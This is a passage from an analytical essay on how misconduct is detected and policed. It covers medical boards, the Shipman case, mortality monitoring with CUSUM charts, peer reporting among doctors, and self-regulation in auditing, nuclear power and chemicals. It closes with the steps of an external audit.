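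Tennessee took serious public action against about 0.02% of its doctors a year, compared with 0.008% in Britain. Allensworth and Gallagher think this is because misconduct is more common in Tennessee, where doctors can profit from unnecessary treatment and opioid prescribing. They may well be right, but their study includes only detected cases, so it can't establish how common misconduct is in either place. The Tennessee decisions do show fairly clearly that detection often fails to end the harm, since the board allowed almost two-thirds of the improper prescribers it identified to stay in practice.

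A patient's last chance to protect herself is to check her doctor's public record. In California, a complaint that ends without formal action stays confidential, even if staff thought it had merit. The Federation's public database, DocInfo, shows final board orders but leaves out hospital sanctions and malpractice payments. Only 27% of people in the Harris survey knew how to find out whether a board had disciplined their doctor.

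### Staff, money and outsiders on the board

Law and Hansen studied why some boards discipline doctors more often than others. They collected data on 65 American boards in 1993, 1996, 1999 and 2003, and compared each board with itself over time so that permanent differences between states could not distort the result. The average board took about seven disciplinary actions a year per 1,000 doctors. Each additional board member per 1,000 doctors was associated with 1.1 more actions, and each additional full-time employee with 0.3 more. Boards that could discipline doctors without consulting another part of the state government took 1.7 more actions than those that could not.

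The finding about board size has the strongest support. The findings about staff and independence are significant only at the 10% level, and the independence finding depends on the few boards that changed status during the period. None of these figures measures detection directly, because a board that disciplines more doctors may be finding more misconduct or punishing smaller offences.

Law and Hansen's study leaves open whether having more non-doctors on a board makes it less lenient. They found no significant effect, which seems to contradict the view that boards are lenient because doctors run them. But no board in the data had a majority of non-doctors, and the estimate is very imprecise. Raising the share of non-doctors from 20% to 50% is estimated to add about 1.5 actions per 1,000 doctors, with a 95% interval from roughly 2 fewer to 5 more.

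The finding about resources fits Allensworth and Gallagher's point about funding. Doctors' licence fees fund most boards, and the doctors on the board pay those fees themselves, so they have a reason to keep the budget small. A small budget leaves little for anything beyond answering complaints.

### How many patients a doctor harms first

Suppose each harm a doctor causes leads to a complaint to the board with probability q, independently of the others, and the board acts after k complaints. It takes an average of 1/q harms to produce each complaint, so the doctor harms an average of k/q patients before the board acts. If q is one-third and k is three, the average is nine patients, including the one whose complaint prompts the board to act, but about 8% of such doctors would harm more than 15.

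One-third is a generous value for q. If only half of harmed patients recognise the harm, a third of those complain, and half of the complaints go to the board, then q is 1/12 and the doctor harms 36 patients first.

The law often requires more than one complaint. In California, the board could discipline a doctor for gross negligence, incompetence or "repeated" negligence, which meant at least two negligent acts, so one ordinary lapse was generally not enough. The law also required the board to destroy the file of a complaint with merit after five years if no action had followed, so a second complaint made six years after the first was treated as a first complaint.

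This rule did the most damage where complaints were rare. If a doctor negligently injures one patient a year and one in ten of those patients complains, complaints arrive every ten years on average, so the expected wait for two is 20 years. But the chance that a complaint follows within five years of the previous one is only 39%, so the expected wait for two complaints within five years of each other is 10 + 10/0.39, or about 35 years. If a third of the patients complained, the rule would lengthen the wait only from 6 years to 6.7. Sala points out that the board couldn't test whether the rule endangered patients, because it had destroyed the files it needed.

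So far the calculation treats each victim's decision to complain as independent. In practice, one patient's complaint can change what others do, and whatever makes a doctor hard to accuse affects all of his patients. The table shows how much these effects can change the result when the board acts after three complaints.

| Assumption about who complains | Average number of patients harmed before the board acts |
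|---|---|
| Each patient has an independent one-third chance of complaining | 9 |
| The same until the first complaint becomes public, after which every new victim complains | 5 |
| The same until the board ignores the first complaint, after which the chance halves | 15 |
| Half of doctors have victims who complain 60% of the time, and half have victims who complain one time in 15 | 25 |

The last row mixes easy and hard cases in the same proportions as the earlier example of yearly audits, and the hard cases again account for most of the average. Doctors in the easy cases harm five patients each before the board acts, compared with 45 each in the hard cases. A doctor can make his own case hard by choosing patients who are confused, dependent on him for drugs or unlikely to be believed. Keeping complaints confidential makes the problem worse, because a woman who thinks she is the only victim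 has less reason to come forward than one who knows of three others.

In *Serious Ethical Violations in Medicine*, James DuBois and colleagues analysed 280 American cases of egregious wrongdoing by doctors. Of these, 97% involved repeated acts, and in at least 20% somebody had reported the doctor and been ignored.

The 97% describes doctors whose conduct was exposed, and repeat offenders are more likely to be exposed. Suppose half of all offending doctors offend once, half offend ten times, and each offence has a 10% chance of exposure. Then 87% of the exposed doctors would be repeat offenders, even though repeat offenders make up only half of all offenders. We therefore can't infer from the study how many doctors offend once and stop, but it does show that the doctors oversight exposes have almost always offended more than once.

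### Harold Shipman

Murder by a doctor is an extreme case for oversight that relies on complaints, because the victims cannot complain. On 31 January 2000, a jury convicted Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, of murdering 15 patients and forging one victim's will. The Shipman Inquiry, a public inquiry led by the judge Janet Smith, then investigated how many others he had killed and why nobody had stopped him. According to its *Sixth Report*, the Inquiry examined 888 cases and concluded that he had killed another 200 patients between March 1975 and June 1998. It had a real suspicion over 45 more deaths.

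Shipman murdered an average of about nine people a year for 23 years. According to the Health Foundation, a British charity, the Inquiry found that nobody complained about him between 1976 and 1998, partly because people revered doctors and partly because they had no good way to report one. Even if some minor complaint was overlooked, none led anyone to the killings. England also had three safeguards that did not depend on complaints: the registration of deaths, the certificates that doctors sign before a cremation, and coroners' investigations of unexplained deaths. The Inquiry found that all three had failed to deter or detect him.

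The Independent reported the Inquiry's view that Shipman might have been exposed as early as 1985, perhaps saving 100 lives, if a coroner, a pathologist and several doctors had not missed important clues. The clearest warning came on 24 March 1998 from Linda Reynolds, a doctor at the practice across the road from Shipman's surgery. She told the local coroner, John Pollard, that an unusually high number of Shipman's patients were dying.

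Reynolds had rightly focused on the death rate among Shipman's patients, but the police investigation that followed barely looked at it. The Independent's *Police made basic errors in Shipman case, inquiry told* reports that the detective inspector in charge kept no written record of his work and did not ask how many of Shipman's patients had died. The Inquiry also found that he had not fully understood the issues. A medical adviser to the health authority examined the records of 14 patients over two days. But a general practitioner writes his own patients' notes, and one who is murdering patients has good reason to make each death look natural. The number of deaths was much harder for Shipman to disguise, and the police could have compared it with the number at neighbouring practices.

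The police dropped the case after four weeks. Shipman then killed three more women, Winifred Mellor, Joan Melia and Kathleen Grundy. The Independent reported the Inquiry's conclusion that quicker action by the police and the coroner would "probably" have saved them. The investigation that caught him began that July, with Grundy's death. He had forged her will, and her daughter, a solicitor, did not believe it was genuine.

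Greater Manchester Police later held an internal inquiry into why the March investigation had failed. Smith described that inquiry as "quite inadequate", according to a government statement in Hansard (2003), the record of the British Parliament. The General Medical Council struck Shipman off its register only after a court had sentenced him to life in prison.

### What monitoring of death rates can and cannot find

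The bodies responsible for general practitioners in Shipman's time had no monitoring system that might have identified him. The data for one existed, since every death in England is recorded on a certificate. But it is statistically difficult to tell a murderer from a doctor who has had a bad year or has very old patients.

One common method is the risk-adjusted cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM. It keeps a running score for each doctor, which rises when a patient dies and falls when a patient survives. *Debate: what is the best method to monitor surgical performance?* gives the formula. If patient t had an expected probability of death p, and the chart is looking for a doctor who multiplies the odds of death by R, the patient adds:

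log[R / (1 − p + Rp)] if the patient dies

log[1 / (1 − p + Rp)] if the patient survives

The score never falls below zero, so a doctor cannot build up credit in good years to offset later deaths. When the score passes a chosen threshold, the chart raises an alarm. The chart also allows for case mix, the differences in how ill doctors' patients are to begin with. With R at 1.5, the death of a patient who had a 5% risk adds 0.38 to the score, while the death of one who had a 50% risk adds 0.18.

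This example is invented and does not reconstruct Shipman's practice. A doctor working alone has 400 elderly patients, each with a 5% risk of dying in a given year, so he should expect 20 deaths a year. He kills enough patients to raise the average to 30. The health authority could flag any practice with an unusually high number of deaths in one year, or it could keep a CUSUM with R at 1.5 and a threshold of 8. The table gives approximate results for each rule.

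| Rule | Average time before the killer triggers an alarm | False alarms a year among 10,000 honest practices |
|---|---|---|
| Flag 30 or more deaths in a year | About 2 years | About 200 |
| Flag 37 or more deaths in a year | More than 8 years | 3 or 4 |
| Keep a running score and flag it at 8 | Between 3 and 4 years | About 5 |

The low yearly threshold would catch the killer quickly, but it would also flag about 200 innocent doctors every year. The high threshold avoids those false alarms, but he would kill 80 or more patients before being flagged. The running score works much better than the high threshold, with about the same number of false alarms, because it carries over the previous year's excess deaths. He would still kill more than 30 people before it raised an alarm, which is terrible but far fewer than the 215 he actually killed.

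Real practices would produce more false alarms than these, because their death rates differ for reasons besides chance. A conscientious doctor who looks after a nursing home might have 30 deaths every year, and if the expected number on the chart were wrongly set at 20, he would look exactly like the murderer. Better estimates of each patient's risk would clear him, but those estimates come from medical records. A killer who writes in the notes that his healthy patients have failing hearts raises their expected risk and lowers his score.

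Small numbers also make failures harder to detect. If the murderer shared his practice with four honest doctors and nobody recorded whose patients had died, the practice would have 110 deaths where it should have 100, a difference that often arises by chance. One year's figures were enough to expose the surgeon in the hypothetical clinic, but if he performed the operation 20 times a year instead of 200, gathering the same evidence would take ten years.

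Gomon, Putter and colleagues (2022) add in *CGR-CUSUM* that most charts for survival data require the user to guess the size of the increase in advance. A bad guess can cause false alarms. Their method estimates the increase from the data.

Hospitals are easier to monitor than single doctors because they treat many more patients. Researchers at Imperial College London have run CUSUM charts on English hospitals since 2007, with monthly alerts covering 122 diagnoses and procedures. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* credits the system with a critical part in starting the investigation of Stafford Hospital, which uncovered severe failings in emergency care. Someone assesses each alert before sending it to the hospital. Because alerts are sometimes wrong, they are treated only as a reason to investigate.

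### What complaints do better

Mortality charts would never have caught Lapaglia, who sold prescriptions, or a doctor who molests his patients. Someone has to choose in advance what a monitoring system will count, and misconduct takes many forms. The Australian agency sorted its notifications into 149 categories, from drunkenness to misleading advertisements. A patient can report any of these even if nobody has set up a system to count it.

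The argument for fire-alarm oversight, which relies on complaints, is strongest for offences where the patient is the only witness. If a doctor assaults a woman during an examination, her word may be the only evidence, and outside checks will not reveal what she can quickly describe.

Relying on complaints is also cheap, at least for the regulator. In 2007–08 the California board had a budget of $52.7 million for about 125,000 doctors, or roughly $420 per doctor. That paid for licensing as well as discipline, and would hardly have covered a serious inspection of every doctor's work. The board's president openly described it as "complaint-driven" and explained that it did not visit hospitals uninvited.

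A board can find cases to investigate without waiting for complaints or inspecting everyone. Allensworth and Gallagher suggest that boards open investigations based on existing information, such as prescribing data, malpractice suits, hospital discipline and criminal records. California's investigators already did a little of this. When they looked into a complaint, they often searched for lawsuits against the same doctor and found other victims who had never contacted the board. Sala found that past malpractice payments helped predict which doctors would later face discipline, which suggests that a board could use them to decide where to look first.

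A board needs strong evidence to take away a licence, but much less to start looking. If it searched a doctor's other cases after the first complaint instead of the third, the average number of patients harmed before the search would fall from nine to three. The search might miss the problem, however. If each complaint set off a new search with an independent chance d of finding the problem, the doctor would harm an average of 1/(q × d) patients before the board found it, where q is the chance that a harmed patient complains. That average is six when q is one-third and d is one-half.

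When d is close to zero, starting early barely helps. Reynolds's warning set off a search within days, but the searchers read 14 sets of notes and did not count the deaths.

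## Peer reporting and industry self-policing

Linda Reynolds, who told the coroner about the deaths among Harold Shipman's patients, was neither a patient nor an inspector. She was a doctor at a neighbouring practice who knew roughly how many deaths to expect. The case for self-regulation assumes that professions contain plenty of people like her, and it rests on four premises:

1. Peers see failures before outsiders do.
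2. Peers can judge whether what they see is a failure.
3. Peers who recognise a failure will report it.
4. The body that receives the report will act.

The argument depends on all four conditions. If each held in 70% of cases, independently of the others, the profession would deal with only 24% of its failures.

### What doctors know about each other

The best evidence on what peers see and report comes from surveys of doctors. *Physicians' Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences Related to Impaired and Incompetent Colleagues* (DesRoches, Rao and colleagues, 2010) describes a 2009 survey of American doctors in seven specialties, with 500 drawn at random from each. Of the 2,938 eligible doctors, 1,891 (64%) replied. Seventeen per cent of respondents had direct personal knowledge, within the previous three years, of a doctor in their hospital, group or practice who was incompetent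 or impaired, for instance by drink or illness.

The share of doctors who know of a colleague unfit to practise can be much higher than the share who are unfit, because several doctors can know about the same colleague. If eight colleagues know about each unfit doctor, 17% of doctors could know of one when only about 2% are unfit. The share who knew of one ranged from 9% of paediatricians to 26% of anaesthetists. Anaesthetists spend their days watching other doctors work, so the opportunity to observe colleagues probably matters a good deal.

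Surveys in Europe also found that many health professionals know of an unfit colleague. Roland, Rao and colleagues (2011), in *Professional values and reported behaviours of doctors in the USA and UK*, put matching questions to 1,078 British doctors and found that 19% had met such a colleague in the previous three years. In the Netherlands, Weenink, Westert and colleagues (2015), in *Am I my brother's keeper?*, surveyed ten health professions and found that 31% had met one in the previous year. That figure includes colleagues at other organisations, and only 28.5% of the people approached replied. If nobody who didn't reply had met an unfit colleague, the figure would still be about 9%.

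These surveys show that many health professionals have information that a licensing board would want. They can't show that colleagues see failures first, because none of them recorded when patients noticed the problem. They also leave out every failure that colleagues missed.

It is less certain whether peers can judge what they see. Of the Dutch professionals who did nothing, 38.5% said they could not prove the problem, which was the most common reason given. DesRoches and colleagues could not verify their respondents' beliefs, and note that some reports of incompetence may have been disagreements over a diagnosis.

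Colleagues can also accuse each other unfairly. In *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation and the Weaponization of Anonymous Reporting*, a survey of about 120 doctors, 62% said hospitals applied their review process inconsistently, and one wrote that the "Chair targets enemies". A survey this small is weak evidence of how common such abuse is, but it suggests why a hospital should not simply believe every report.

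### How many speak up

Among American doctors who knew of an unfit colleague, 67% said they had reported the most recent one. The true share is probably lower, since people are reluctant to admit that they stayed silent. The figure also includes reports to hospitals and professional societies. The American Medical Association advises doctors to go first to clinical authorities such as a hospital's peer review body, so many of these reports may never have reached a licensing board.

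In an earlier survey by the same research group, 45% of the doctors who had met an unfit colleague had not reported them, according to Relias Media's *Physicians may not report their impaired colleagues*. Reporting rose from 55% to 67% between the two surveys, but the researchers revised the questionnaire in between, so the rise may not reflect a real change.

DesRoches and colleagues asked everyone who knew of an unfit colleague whether they had ever failed to report one in those three years, and why. Nineteen per cent had not reported because they thought someone else was dealing with the problem, 15% because they expected nothing to happen as a result, and 12% because they feared retribution.

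Leaving it to someone else is a well-known problem in game theory. In the volunteer's dilemma, which the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described in 1985, each of n witnesses gains b if at least one of them reports, and anyone who reports pays a cost c that is smaller than b. A witness is indifferent between reporting and waiting when the chance that all the others stay silent equals c/b. If every witness reports with the same probability, the chance that nobody reports is:

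(c/b)^(n/(n − 1))

If a witness loses a third as much by reporting a failure as they gain from its being reported, a lone witness will always report it. With two witnesses, the chance that nobody reports it is 11%. That chance rises to 25% with five witnesses and 30% with ten, so adding colleagues who know about a failure can make it less likely that anyone reports it.

The American survey only partly fits this model. Doctors in hospitals, who presumably had more fellow witnesses, reported 76% of the time, compared with 44% for doctors in solo or two-person practices. DesRoches and colleagues suggest that doctors in small practices may not know how to report, or may depend on their colleagues for referrals. In the model's terms, both would make reporting more burdensome, and this seems to outweigh any advantage of having fewer witnesses. Graduates of foreign medical schools also reported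 less often than American graduates (45% against 73%), perhaps because they felt more exposed to retaliation.

In Britain, 73% of doctors who knew of an unfit colleague had reported the colleague. Of those who stayed silent, 34% gave fear of retribution as a reason, compared with 12% of American doctors who stayed silent. That difference could be due to chance, because both surveys included few such doctors.

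Roland and colleagues also found that, among doctors who knew of an unfit colleague, 72% of Americans had stopped referring patients to him, compared with only 17% of British doctors. A doctor who does this protects her own patients and avoids conflict, but the colleague continues to treat other doctors' patients.

In the Dutch survey, 69% of those who had met an unfit colleague took some action, which looks similar to the American figure, but most of them talked to the colleague or to other staff. Only about one in six of those who acted, or roughly 12% of everyone who had met an unfit colleague, made a formal report, even counting reports to their own organisation's board. Informal action may still have been worthwhile, since respondents said that 29% of actions led to an improvement plan and 24% to the colleague leaving the job. However, a colleague who leaves may find work elsewhere,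 and the new employer may not hear about the problem.

Hospitals can make reporting easier. Vanderbilt University's medical centre runs a system through which staff at 193 hospitals report unprofessional behaviour by doctors. According to VUMC News' *Study tallies reports of unprofessional behavior among physicians* (2024), 9.1% of 35,120 doctors received at least one report in five years, and fewer than 1% received two or more. Unprofessional behaviour includes rudeness to a nurse, so the figures don't measure incompetence, but they show that co-workers will use such a system.

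### What happens after a report

Some American medical boards tolerated known over-prescribers, which might look like protecting friends. Kaynak and Rahman examined one state board's recorded deliberations to find out why it was lenient. In 112 opioid cases between 2015 and 2019, all involving doctors already found guilty, the board revoked only six licences, though other doctors gave theirs up voluntarily.

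Sympathy for the doctor explained leniency in only six cases. In 73, board members believed that a colleague who had done wrong needed retraining and supervision more than punishment. In another 21, they accepted a light penalty because a trial would take too long. One doctor had prescribed opioids so carelessly that several members thought a 30-day suspension and three years' probation far too lenient. They approved the penalty anyway, after another member warned that the doctor could otherwise practise without restrictions for two or three years while awaiting trial.

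Ten cases involved gaps between states. While the board was investigating a doctor whose patients had died of overdoses, he got a licence in another state. Boards reported only final decisions to the national database, so the new state had no record of the investigation.

A government agency with the same budget and six meetings a year would face the same delays, though it might be less inclined to forgive over-prescribers. The leniency that comes from doctors' shared beliefs is a problem specific to self-regulation.

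### When accounting firms reviewed each other

American accountants tried a stronger version of self-regulation, in which peers searched for failures instead of waiting to notice them. After a series of scandals in the 1970s, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants took charge of policing the firms that audited listed companies. By the 1990s, these firms had to have a peer review every three years.

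*The credibility of self-regulation* (Hilary and Lennox, 2005) covers 1,001 of these reviews from 1997 to 2003. In 914 of them, a single accounting firm reviewed another, and the firm under review could choose its reviewer. The Institute prohibited two firms from reviewing each other, and Hilary and Lennox found no cases of this. But the rule still allowed A to review B, B to review C and C to review A. The largest firms also had few possible reviewers of their own size.

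Reviewers interviewed staff and read a sample of the files from past audits, mainly to check the firm's quality controls. They did not directly test whether the audit work was right, so a firm could hide poor work by tidying its files and coaching its staff. The reviewers then published one of four opinions: clean, unmodified with weaknesses, modified, or adverse. In one adverse opinion, the reviewer found that five of the six audits it examined were substandard.

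Critics thought peer review was far too friendly. A former chairman of the SEC, the financial regulator, told the Senate in 2002 that it was "too incestuous", and even the Public Oversight Board, which monitored it, admitted that people saw it as "clubby". Deloitte had reviewed Arthur Andersen and given it a pass at about the time Enron collapsed.

In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, Congress replaced peer review for auditors of listed companies with inspections by the staff of a new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB inspects a firm every year if the firm audits more than 100 listed companies, and at least every three years otherwise.

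### Did outside inspection work better?

Hilary and Lennox's results are evidence against the view that peer review was worthless. In the year after the opinion, firms with clean opinions gained clients equal to 3.5% of their total, while firms with modified or adverse opinions lost 6.8%. They found no such movement in the year before the opinion, which makes it less likely that clients already knew which firms were bad. Clients also responded only to weaknesses they could not have seen for themselves.

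So the reviewers gave clients new information and were willing to criticise a competitor in public. But most of the firms were small, with a median of 25 staff and one listed client, and the sample excluded Andersen. Hilary and Lennox also acknowledge that an opinion can be informative about the weaknesses reviewers found even if they missed many others. Their study is therefore much more informative about whether peers can judge a failure than about how many failures they find.

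Clients seem to have learned less about their auditors after the PCAOB took over from peer reviewers. In *Auditing the auditors* (2010), Lennox and Pittman found that clients did not treat PCAOB inspection reports as a useful signal of quality. One likely reason is that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act keeps criticism of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problem within a year. Peer reviewers had published this kind of criticism, and clients had mainly used it to judge auditors. The PCAOB also used the old peer reviews to choose weaker firms for its first inspections.

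Clients may learn less from inspections even if inspections improve audits. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, studied foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some of them in countries that blocked American inspectors. The auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. Countries that blocked inspections may have differed in other ways, but this is better evidence than a comparison of audits before and after 2002, when the Enron scandal alone would have made auditors more careful.

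The reform may also have driven out some of the worst firms. *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 small auditors left the market after the Act and tended to be worse than those that stayed. *From peer review to PCAOB inspections* (Löhlein, 2016) reviewed research on both systems and found conflicting evidence. On balance, outside inspection probably improved audits somewhat, while giving the public less information about which firms were weak.

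### Inspection by peers at nuclear plants

The nuclear industry is the usual example of self-regulation that works. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within months, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect each other's plants. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explains that they were willing to do this because another accident anywhere could have turned the public against every reactor in the country. Each company therefore had a stake in how the worst one ran its plants.

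INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other utilities, who spend about two weeks watching operators work. INPO then rates the plant from 1 to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public, but its president has disclosed them to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, where a poor rating is humiliating.

Poor ratings can also be expensive. The utilities' mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when setting premiums. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, all reactor owners must help pay if damage from an accident at one plant exceeds that plant's insurance coverage.

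Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant, also in Pennsylvania, suggests that all this was still not enough. INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. Managers could ignore the criticism until March 1987, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's board that its senior managers were to blame, and the chief executive and president left the following year.

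Rees's evidence consists mainly of interviews and case histories, so he can't separate INPO's effect from that of the NRC, which also became much stricter after 1979. Both bodies also missed years of corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, despite inspecting it. In 2002, workers there discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressurised coolant. The company later admitted that its staff had given the NRC false information. INPO may well have made plants safer, but this case shows that a company could still hide a severe failure from both its peers and its regulator.

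### Promises without inspection in the chemical industry

Chemical companies had a similar reason to police each other. In 1984, a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The American industry's trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which committed every member to codes on pollution, worker safety and emergency planning. In the 1990s, companies assessed their own compliance, with no inspections by the association and no regular penalties for falling short.

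King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared toxic releases from 1987 to 1996 at plants owned by members and non-members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, adjusting for plant size and type of business. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to belong. Members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members, even though they had more room to improve.

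The natural explanation is that poor performers joined to benefit from the other members' reputation. But because companies chose whether to join, members may have done even worse outside the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this self-selection and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%.

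In a companion study, the same two economists found that members had substantially fewer accidents, so calling Responsible Care a sham is too simple. Perhaps members worked harder to prevent explosions and leaks, which make the news, than to reduce routine emissions. In the 2000s, the association began to require outside certification of members' management systems.

### Companies that report themselves

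Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency has offered reduced fines to companies that report their own violations. If a company finds a violation through systematic checks, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it promptly, the agency waives the punitive part of the fine. A company that found the violation by chance can still have that part reduced by 75%. The offer excludes repeat violations and those that cause serious harm.

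To see when disclosure pays, let P be the fine, C the cost of fixing the problem, r the share of the fine that remains after disclosure, and d the probability that inspectors find the violation anyway. Silence costs d(P + C) on average, and disclosure costs rP + C. The company saves money by disclosing only if:

d > (rP + C) / (P + C)

If the fine is $100,000 and repairs cost $40,000, a purely self-interested company will confess only if d, the probability of detection, exceeds 29%, even when the agency waives the whole fine. If a quarter of the fine remains, d must exceed 46%. Forgiveness alone isn't enough because a company that stays silent also avoids paying for repairs unless it is caught.

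In *Coerced Confessions*, Short and Toffel (2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if the authorities had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action against them. Promises of immunity also increased disclosure.

In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), the same researchers found that companies that disclosed violations later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also inspected these companies less afterwards. Companies that already planned to improve may have been more willing to disclose, so disclosure may not have caused the improvement. Disclosure was still useful to regulators, who could send inspectors elsewhere.

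Disclosure worked less well for the companies that most needed reform. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel followed facilities that had promised to police themselves. Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to keep the promise, and heavily surveilled ones were more likely to.

Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, found that most violations companies disclosed themselves, such as missing reports, were minor compared with those EPA inspectors found. A company that admits to late paperwork might be hiding an illegal discharge, so regulators would be unwise to treat a minor confession as proof of general honesty.

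### What separates the programmes that work

| Programme | Who else pays for one member's failure | How failures come to light | What a poor performer risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors reporting colleagues | Hardly anyone | A colleague speaks up | Usually retraining or restrictions |
| Accounting peer review | Hardly anyone, and rivals may gain clients | A reviewer, usually chosen by the firm, reads files | Losing some clients |
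| Nuclear peer inspection | Every reactor owner | A visiting team watches the work | Higher premiums, peer pressure and, from the NRC, closure |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Other chemical companies, through their reputation | Members assess themselves | Very little |
| Self-disclosure to the EPA | Hardly anyone | The company confesses | The full fine if inspectors find the violation first |

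Companies that share losses have a reason to want strict rules for their industry, but each may not have enough reason to obey them. Suppose an industry has 50 companies, and each could spend $10 million on safety to reduce the industry's expected losses by $30 million. If all 50 share those losses equally, a company that spends the money reduces its own expected losses by only $0.6 million. Every company would gain $20 million if all spent the money, so all might vote for a rule requiring it. But each would gain more by breaking the rule while the others complied.

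The chemical industry's shared reputation was not enough to make companies comply with Responsible Care, its self-regulation program. Sanctions can add the missing incentive, but only if someone finds out who broke the rules. A company that avoids the spending needed to comply is unlikely to report this on a self-assessment form. Responsible Care relied on members' own attestations that they complied, whereas visiting teams from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can watch the work itself.

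An outside regulator gives the industry's own body a threat it can use against members. The NRC's closure of Peach Bottom gave force to INPO's criticism, and recent enforcement made companies report their own violations to the EPA. The regulator must also be credible. American accounting had the SEC as its outside regulator throughout the 1990s, but a firm that received a poor review had little reason to expect serious action from the SEC.

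Five programmes are too few to show how much each condition contributes. The nuclear industry also has few owners, who run similar plants and can't easily move them abroad, so its methods might not transfer to an industry with thousands of small companies. The case for inspection and a credible regulator is the strongest, because Short and Toffel's evidence from many facilities supports it. Evidence for shared liability comes mostly from nuclear power.

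### When the outside regulator is captured

All this assumes that the outside regulator is stricter than the industry. Hilary and Lennox cite the economist George Stigler's 1971 warning that an industry may capture the agency that regulates it. If that happens, replacing a professional body with a government one may give the public a false sense of security. It may also lose the expertise and goodwill that made some peers willing to talk. After her survey appeared, DesRoches called self-regulation "our best alternative" but thought it needed strengthening, according to KFF Health News' *Doctors Reluctant To Report Colleagues For Being Impaired, Incompetent*.

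The PCAOB has already had one serious lapse. Between 2015 and 2017, the accounting firm KPMG, with the help of former PCAOB employees it had hired, obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect and improved the files before inspectors arrived. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

A newer concern is political pressure. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), the SEC under President Trump replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. In August 2026, the PCAOB published its 2025 inspection results for the four largest firms, which audit about 80% of the American stock market by value. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 8% of the audits they examined in 2025, down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2022 and 2023. At Ernst & Young, the rate fell from 37% to 5% in two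 years.

The post puts the probability that chance explains the overall drop from 2024 to 2025 at 1 in 14,000, but this doesn't show whether audits got better or inspection got weaker. Audits had been improving, and the earlier trend would have brought the rate to between 14% and 17% in 2025. If the true rate followed that trend, the published reports contained about half the deficiencies they would have under the old standard.

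Firms can challenge draft findings privately before publication. Some may have persuaded the board to remove findings, though the post describes this suspicion as speculation. The law keeps the process secret, so the public can't compare the drafts with the final reports. The clients' audit committees could ask their auditors what changed, and Congress could probably demand the records.

This is a good reason not to rely on the PCAOB alone, but a weak argument for returning to peer review, because firms would again choose their own reviewers. A second body that inspected the same firms and published its own findings would make capture easier to detect. If one body's deficiency rate fell to 8% while the other's stayed near 17%, someone would have to explain the gap. At present, the main independent comparison comes from companies' later restatements of their accounts, which can take years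 to appear.

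## What an external audit can and cannot find

When PCAOB inspectors find nothing wrong with an audit, they confirm that the auditor did the work the standards require, but they don't measure how many false accounts that work can expose. That number depends on which records the auditor reads, whether she can recognise a false one, and whether she benefits from reporting it.

### The steps of an audit

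An audit starts from a claim. Suppose the hypothetical clinic tells an insurer that 40 of last year's 1,000 operations led to complications. The true number is 56, but the fifth surgeon recorded only 8 of his 24. The insurer sends an auditor to check.

The auditor needs criteria, or rules for judging whether the claim is true. For example, she might count any infection or second operation within 30 days. If nobody set the rule beforehand, the clinic could argue that each case she found was too mild to count.

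Rereading every file would take too long, so she then takes a sample of the 960 files that record no complication. She could draw the sample at random or concentrate on the operations where she thinks errors are most likely.

The auditor can read the surgeon's notes, compare them with the pharmacy's antibiotic records, or telephone the patients. The patients' answers are better evidence here than the notes, because the surgeon wrote the notes.

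An error is material if it could change the decision of someone who relies on the claim. If the insurer wouldn't care about a difference of two or three operations, the auditor need not look for errors that small. Auditors of company accounts often begin with a threshold of about 5% of pre-tax profit, so at a company with pre-tax profits of $1 billion, they may tolerate errors totaling less than $50 million.

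For audits of company accounts, the International Federation of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 200* requires "reasonable assurance", which is high but not absolute. The auditor reaches it by reducing the risk of a wrong opinion to an "acceptably low level", which the standard does not express as a percentage. For a smaller fee, a client can order a review, in which the accountant mostly asks questions and compares figures, then reports whether anything suggested a problem.

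Finally, the auditor gives an opinion. It is clean if she has found no material error. She qualifies it if a material error affects only part of the claim, and gives an adverse opinion if the error makes the whole claim misleading. If the clinic refuses her the files she needs, she can issue a disclaimer, which means she gives no opinion.

### What the standards require about fraud

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the auditing rules that most countries outside the United States follow. Its revised standard, *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025), applies to accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, so for most companies it will first apply to the 2027 accounts.

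Under this standard, auditors must plan their work to get reasonable assurance that no fraud has made the accounts materially wrong. They have to discuss how managers could falsify the accounts and hide it. They must start by presuming that revenue figures carry a risk of fraud, and must assume at every company that managers might override the controls. They therefore test journal entries (the individual bookkeeping records behind the accounts), check whether managers' past estimates were biased, and ask what business purpose any large, unusual transaction serves. They also have to vary their tests so that the company can't predict them.

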